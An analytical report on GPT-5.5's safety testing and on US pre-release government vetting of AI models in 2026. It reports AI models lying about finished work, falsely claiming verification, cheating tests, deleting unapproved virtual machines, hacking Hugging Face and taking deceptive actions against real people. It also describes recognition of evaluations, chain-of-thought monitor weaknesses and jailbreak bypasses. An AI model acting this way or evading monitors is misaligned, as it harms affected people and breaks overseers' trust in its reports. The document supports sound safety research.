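OpenAI judged GPT-5.5 to be on par with GPT-5.4 in handling requests for prohibited content. The score for hateful content fell from 0.943 to 0.868, but OpenAI traced this to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The score for extremism fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.925.

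### Lying about an impossible task

Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers or users don't share. Before GPT-5.5's release, Apollo tested it for covert actions, in which a model strategically hides or misrepresents something its users or developers would consider important. GPT-5.5 showed deception on only one of these tests, a programming task that can't be completed, where an honest model would report that it had failed.

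| Apollo's measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lied about completing the impossible task | 29% | 7% | 10% |
| Voiced suspicion of an alignment test | 22.1% | 17.3% | 11.7% |

The 29% depends heavily on what counts as a lie. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5's rate on the same task fell from 57% to 2.1% when Apollo adopted a stricter definition of deception in 2025. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is more informative than the 29%, if Apollo graded both models the same way. That comparison is a good reason for programmers to run the tests themselves when GPT-5.5 reports that a hard job is done.

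Evidence from more ordinary use is less discouraging. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 write new answers to real ChatGPT conversations, and found that some kinds of deception were more common than with GPT-5.4 and others less common. Mowshowitz read OpenAI's chart as showing that GPT-5.5 was much less likely to pass off partial answers as complete or invent the results of tools. It more often gave overconfident answers or pretended to be human. This is compatible with Apollo's result, because most ordinary requests can be completed, which gives the model less occasion to lie about finishing them.

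OpenAI also recorded more made-up facts, but suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms, and promised to investigate. Mowshowitz thought that a company without time to check a suspected flaw in its test has to assume the worst.

Apollo also found that GPT-5.5 was better at sabotage than the earlier models tested when a test called for it. It scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.61 for the strongest earlier model, and beat the human score on every hard task that had one. These scores measure its ability to sabotage, not its inclination to do so. Overall, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm from scheming than earlier models.

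### Why suspicion of a test matters

A model that behaves well because it identifies a situation as a test may behave differently when it doesn't. The more often a model identifies situations as tests, the less its good results show about how it behaves in ordinary use.

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly to hide an ability. In one test, Apollo gave the model a reason to score below 50%, but it scored 99.6%. It was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's tasks of this kind. However, it voiced suspicion in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to do badly and in none of the others. In some samples it called the task a "sandbagging/deception eval". The score therefore can't show whether GPT-5.5 had no tendency to hide its abilities or did well because it recognized the test.

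The bad results are harder to excuse by saying the model suspected it was being tested. A model trying to impress its examiners would have little reason to lie to them about unfinished work. It might still act carelessly because it believes it is in a toy environment, a possibility OpenAI raises in the GPT-5.6 card.

It is uncertain how often GPT-5.5 suspected it was being tested. GPT-5.5's own card gives 22.1%, while the GPT-5.6 card gives 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The two figures presumably come from different checkpoints or sets of tests. Both count only cases where the model put its suspicion into words.

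Tests written to check a model's behavior are easy for the model to recognize. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that the reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.2, mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of samples from a set of scheming tests, but in only 0.018% of real ChatGPT conversations.

### Replaying real coding sessions

The replays of staff coding sessions avoid much of this problem because they start from real work. In those replays, GPT-5.5 overstepped users' requests more often than GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the new model rewrites only the final turn of each session. Another language model imitates the responses of its tools, so the new model can't delete real files or send out real data. A monitor, also a language model, then checks the new turn for misbehavior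 and rates its severity from 0 to 4.

The simulated tools have to be convincing, so the model that imitates them can consult the original session, a copy of the code from that moment and a database of past tool responses. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.4 to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose correctly 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 in several categories, but almost entirely at low severity. The rate at severity 3 was 0.01% for both models, and nothing reached severity 4. On a similar but not identical scale, OpenAI later defined severity 3 as behavior that a reasonable user would "likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off monitoring.

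The increase in minor misbehavior is probably real. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's own sessions with GPT-5.4, the misbehavior rates were close to those in actual use, so replaying sessions doesn't seem to create misbehavior by itself.

The tie at 0.01% is weaker evidence. According to its paper, OpenAI used about 120,000 staff sessions to test GPT-5.5. In a sample of that size, 0.01% is about 12 sessions per model, so one model's true rate could easily be twice the other's. The measured rate also depends on the monitor's accuracy. The monitor gave the right warning 97.6% of the time on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labeled severity 3, each checked ten times, but only 69% of the time on 63 borderline cases.

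### Reading the chain of thought

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. Suppose a coding agent changes a test so that its program passes. The change alone may not reveal whether the agent fixed a faulty test or cheated. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can catch the cheating if the reasoning includes a plan to change the test because the program is broken.

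This works only if the reasoning reflects what drives the model's behavior. OpenAI tests this by having a monitor infer something about the model's behavior from its chain of thought. The score combines the share of true cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that flagged everything would score zero. On average, GPT-5.5's reasoning was about as easy to monitor as that of earlier GPT-5 models.

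It did worse on two sets of health questions. In one, the patient suggests a diagnosis, and the monitor has to judge whether the suggestion influenced the model. In its reasoning, GPT-5.5 often treated the suggestion as a possible trap and didn't cite it as evidence, but it was still more likely to give that diagnosis as its answer. OpenAI concluded that the reasoning had become a less faithful account of how the model reached its answer. In the other set, the monitor produced more false positives, but the score was still 96%.

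OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.5 could control its reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. A model that can do this might also be able to hide a plan. For chains of thought 50,000 characters long, GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.5% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI took this as a reason to be more confident in its monitoring.

Mowshowitz objected that the model might not be trying, and OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 card gives this objection some support. According to the card, GPT-5.5 often considered at length whether to obey such instructions, so some failures may have been refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol more often simply complied, and succeeded 1.3% of the time on chains of about 5,000 tokens, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

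A better reason for confidence is that GPT-5.5 couldn't do much without writing its reasoning down. AISI estimated that without a visible chain of thought, it could handle math problems that take a person about 2.3 minutes. A long, complicated scheme would probably need written reasoning, which a monitor could read.

Training can spoil this kind of oversight. If developers penalize a model for writing down bad plans, it may learn to carry them out without mentioning them in its reasoning. OpenAI tries not to grade the chain of thought during training for this reason, but has disclosed that it accidentally did so with several models, not including GPT-5.5. It found no clear sign of damage in the affected models. In an outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of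 the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

### Was the system card too thin?

Mowshowitz thought GPT-5.5 was unlikely to pose big new risks, but called the evidence in its system card "pretty thin", especially next to Anthropic's much longer cards. He was not confident that OpenAI's tests would detect a new kind of misalignment, and relied more on the overall picture, including how people reacted to the model. He wanted every company to run all the tests that any of them runs, which would also let people compare their models.

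When a company releases a slightly better model every few weeks, no single release will seem shocking. Public reaction is therefore a poor warning sign, which makes the formal tests more important.

The card does include work by five outside organizations: Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio, CAISI and AISI. This answers the criticism well for hacking and biology. But only Apollo tested for deception, while the other four examined dangerous capabilities or safeguards.

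One of OpenAI's experiments supports Mowshowitz's main worry. To test how its monitor would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehavior, OpenAI removed the descriptions of known kinds from the monitor's instructions one at a time. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3. OpenAI's staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, so they would probably have missed most of the serious cases of a new kind. OpenAI said it was developing further stages to flag unusual cases with lower ratings for staff.

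OpenAI was fairly open about other limits. It described the coding replays as an additional signal about risks inside the company, not a measure of how the model would behave for customers. It doesn't expect the replay method to measure behavior rarer than about one message in 200,000. The method's forecasts for more common behavior can also be far off. One example is "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2.

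OpenAI concluded in the card that it had no evidence that GPT-5.5 was inclined to copy itself out of the company or sabotage the company's research, or that it could work alone for long enough to do either. This argument rests partly on the model's tendency to lose track of long tasks, so it gets weaker as models become more capable.

### What later tests found

In July, AISI published an analysis of cheating in its cyber tests. It defined cheating as breaking a task's rules or leaving its permitted scope to reach the goal. All five models it examined sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

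| Model | Test runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The order of the OpenAI models is doubtful. AISI had 475 runs for GPT-5.4, and with similar numbers for the others, chance could explain the gaps between them. AISI's results in the GPT-5.6 card reverse the order of GPT-5.5 (15%) and Sol (12%).

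When asked afterward, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Their reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, though AISI couldn't check this for GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to that model's chain of thought.

AISI also placed models in the middle of AI safety research that someone had already begun to sabotage. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each actively continued the sabotage about 1% of the time, compared with 2% for GPT-5.4.

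GPT-5.6 Sol looked worse in other tests. Among the tricks that spoiled METR's estimate of its time horizon, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests it would face. In OpenAI's own replays, Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, in about one coding task in 400, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. (The GPT-5.5 card's rate of 0.01% isn't directly comparable because OpenAI changed the scale.)

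OpenAI described several cases from its own offices. In one, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines, and when Sol couldn't find them, it wiped three others without asking. In another, it wrote in a research draft that it had verified an equation when it knew it hadn't. OpenAI partly blamed the model's greater persistence, which it had also credited for GPT-5.5's success on simulated networks.

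METR found it partly reassuring that this misbehavior was open. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating and staff report it, they would probably catch something worse too. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report under their agreement. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

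Apollo's results for Sol are just as hard to interpret. Sol's output expressed suspicion of a test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for the GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Sol may have recognized fewer tests, or it may have recognized them but mentioned it less often.

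## Should governments test such models before release?

GPT-5.5 supports the case for government testing before release, because the UK's AISI found a way past the model's cyber safeguards that OpenAI then worked to close. But OpenAI could have ignored the finding, and AISI was never able to confirm the fix. Over the next three months, the US government moved from voluntary testing to direct intervention. It barred foreigners from using one of Anthropic's models, which led Anthropic to withdraw it, and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. As of December 2026, no federal law requires developers to let the government test a model before release.

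### What the testers of GPT-5.5 could do

OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, two versions of GPT-5.5. One was close to the version customers would get, and the other refused fewer requests. Testers want the second kind because they can't see what a model is able to do when it refuses, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal. OpenAI took part voluntarily, and neither body could order it to change the model or postpone the launch.

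OpenAI reports that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in long agentic sessions. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times in response, but AISI couldn't check the final version.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It did have other evidence, since the final safeguards blocked every verified serious jailbreak that outside experts had found in separate tests. But OpenAI already knew about those attacks. A regulator with the power to delay the launch could have insisted on finishing the check.

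The public learned much more about AISI's results than about CAISI's. The system card gives success rates, margins of error and token limits for AISI's tests, and AISI later published more itself. The card has only two short passages on CAISI's tests, without any scores. OpenAI reports there that CAISI found only modest gains in dangerous abilities, but not how many tasks it used, how long it had or whether it raised any objections. Some of this may be too sensitive to publish. Still, OpenAI wrote both summaries, and readers can check only the one about AISI against a more detailed account.

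### From deregulation to vetting

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under President Joe Biden. A Biden executive order also required developers to share the results of their own safety tests with the government. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his administration later renamed the institute. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "under the guise of national security." CAISI still kept testing models, under agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had first made in 2024.

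The administration's attitude changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On May 4, the *New York Times* reported that Trump was considering an executive order that could have several agencies test new models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* added that the White House's cyber office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

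The next day, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The Commerce Department had also renegotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. SecureWorld wrote that every major American lab now took part, although Meta was not among the companies listed.

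CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. For the new ones, it would use a task force called TRAINS, which draws on specialists from defense, energy, health and other agencies. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that the government had not disclosed the details of the agreements or what controls might follow a bad result.

### Why GPT-5.5 mattered

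GPT-5.5 was on general sale and had much of the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted. Officials therefore had less reason to hope that one company's caution would give them more time. At around the same time, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to 70 more organizations, but limiting access to that model achieved less after GPT-5.5's release.

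Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at long attacks, so Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* went too far in describing GPT-5.5 as "now matching" the capabilities of Mythos. GPT-5.5 also didn't start the policy change, since one of Axios' sources said the Pentagon plan was in the works before Mythos Preview came out. But its release showed that the problem would not be limited to one cautious company.

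### The order of June 2

Officials argued for weeks about how strict the executive order should be. In late May, Trump postponed a signing ceremony over concerns that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The order Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days.

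The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer can do three things:

1. Ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of cyber abilities.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
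3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order expressly does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for new models.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come earlier than the public release that news reports often cited. Its threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly in biology might not be covered. The order also gives CAISI no role by name. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, and they only have to consult the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of.

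The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but thought it created a significant new system for government review. Events later that month suggested that companies would find it hard to refuse.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. On June 12, it received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected partners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

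The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 could find all the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

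If customers can already get an ability from GPT-5.5, withdrawing a newer model that offers it does little to protect anyone. This argument is strong for the flaws in Amazon's report, although it comes from the company that had the most to gain from it. The argument doesn't show what a better bypass might have extracted from Fable 5, a more capable model.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick was vaguer, describing the two weeks of work as ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

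Fable 5 went through government testing before its launch. Anthropic says it tested the safeguards with the US government, AISI and others for thousands of hours in total. The testing didn't prevent a reversal three days after release, because nobody had agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify one.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would score much higher on the number of kinds of attack, since it worked on every request in the test. Yet the government withdrew Fable 5 from the market and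 let OpenAI release GPT-5.5. OpenAI had tried to fix its problem before launch, but the contrast is still a good argument for a common standard.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. The US government had not previously asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI confirmed the request the next day. In an announcement that Willison quoted, OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities, and was starting with a limited preview "at their request."

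Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, not because it was becoming stricter in general. OpenAI could in principle have declined, but Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model, and the government had made a rival withdraw a model less than two weeks earlier.

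OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9, after a limited preview. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards on Sol, the largest model, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. The delay between the preview and the full release probably accounts for little of this improvement, because OpenAI wrote when the preview began that it had already spent several weeks looking for weaknesses and hardening the system.

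### A framework the public can't read

The White House finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline and decided not to publish it. The order had classified the cyber tests and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

The known details come from people who attended briefings. Mills reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. (A closed model's developer does not release its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.) Officials from several agencies carry out the 30-day review, during which the models stay in high-security storage with detailed logs and limits on employees' access.

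The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. That spares smaller developers some work, but it also exempts the Chinese open models that worry Washington most (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Some open-model developers feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefings could struggle to decide whether to take part.

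Critics with very different politics objected to the White House's decision not to publish its framework for evaluating AI models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and argued that the country can't regulate such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger rules, said a rulebook that only tech companies have seen doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears too much regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime."

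Publishing the test questions could help attackers and let developers train for the test, which is a good reason to keep them secret. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, because the public could know who decides, how long they have to decide and how a company can appeal without learning how to attack a computer.

### Does testing make a release safer?

The best argument for government testing is that it can find problems the developer missed. AISI found such problems in GPT-5.5. SecureWorld describes an earlier case in which testers working with CAISI found they could get past Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had reviewed the request, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses. Governments also have knowledge that companies lack. An aide to Senator Maria Cantwell said tests related to biological or nuclear weapons might need national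 security expertise, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

But a test covers one version of a model, and the model and its safeguards can change afterward. AISI's unfinished check of GPT-5.5 is one example. In August, officials tried to reduce the problem by asking companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. CAISI's agreements also allow testing after release, and Cantwell wants testing to be continuous.

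Testing before release can also come too late. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to agents that were evaluating an unreleased model and had begun sharing partial exploits with one another. A review just before launch can't prevent what a model does inside the company in the preceding months. The limits on employees' access may help a little, but only during the review.

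Government tests carry risks too, and a country that requires more of them will need testers who can contain the models. In July, AISI's cyber tests led to 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including fake accounts and deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. It is now building stricter network controls and live monitoring.

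CAISI may find that difficult. SecureWorld pointed out that the agency has no permanent legal standing, and that Collin Burns lost his job as director after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. In June, Anthropic offered the government staff and computing power for testing. That would help an agency short of both, but also make it more dependent on a company it is supposed to check.

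### How much would the delay cost?

DeepLearning.AI's article argues that required testing would put American developers at a disadvantage to foreign ones. It also warns of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep out competitors, and favors letting the market develop standard tests.

GPT-5.5 gives a rough idea of how much a delay for testing would matter. OpenAI released it seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and it led the Intelligence Index for five weeks. A 30-day wait at the end of development would have taken up much of either period. If every leading American company had to wait equally long, the delay would not put any of them behind the others, but Chinese developers could catch up a little.

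The actual delay should be shorter than 30 days, because government testers can work while the company finishes its own tests, as they did with GPT-5.5. Asking for a nearly finished model makes this overlap harder. Testing closer to release better reflects what customers will get, but is more likely to delay the launch.

The leading developers have mostly cooperated. Sources at those companies told Axios in May that they hoped to avoid "more draconian steps" and to get defensive tools to security workers sooner. OpenAI still prefers broad access. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck also sees a commercial motive, because voluntary testing makes AI companies look responsible while increasing demand for security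 products.

### Who should decide?

The Fable 5 case gave critics a reason to worry about political favoritism. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and Burns's removal showed that this fight could affect CAISI. Anthropic then received an order that took effect immediately, while OpenAI received a request it could discuss beforehand.

The evidence for favoritism is far from conclusive. The government restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later, and Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Fable 5. The government also learned of Amazon's report only after Fable 5 was on sale, when it was too late for a limited preview. But officials gave Anthropic no detailed written reasons, so outsiders can't judge whether they applied the same standard to both companies.

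Representative Lori Trahan argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned," rather than in the national security apparatus. Civilian oversight would make favoritism easier to detect, though the agency would still need classified help with some tests. A right to challenge decisions in court would protect companies more directly.

### The law in December 2026

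Testing before release still depends on CAISI's voluntary agreements and the June order. The government could presumably use export controls, as it did against Fable 5. Congress has several competing proposals, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3952 | Sens. Young and Cantwell | Puts CAISI on a legal footing and has it develop voluntary testing standards |
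| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | Requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and the very largest to hire licensed outside auditors |
| "Kill switch" bill | Rep. Lieu | Lets the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies |
| Senate draft | Sens. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Requires developers to design against catastrophic risks and lets the government block a release, subject to challenge in court |
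| Cantwell's principles | Sen. Cantwell | Federal standards, with continuous testing by the government and outside groups |

Both House bills date from July 23. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, links the shutdown bill to the Hugging Face incident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the emergency power. That power would apply once a model was already causing trouble, so it wouldn't replace a check before launch.

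The Senate draft would change a release like GPT-5.5's more than the other proposals would, because the government could have stopped OpenAI from selling the model until AISI or CAISI had checked the final safeguards. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that the senators had not published a text or decided how much power the government would have. They also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz later spoke of "independent judges."

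Both the Senate draft and an early version of the FRONTIER Act would override some state AI laws. The House version would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Congress would also have to decide which models to cover. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says the act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that officials could adjust. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-5.5, so outsiders can't tell whether the act would have covered it. Training computation is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. The NSA's threshold is based directly on cyber ability, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it meets that threshold.
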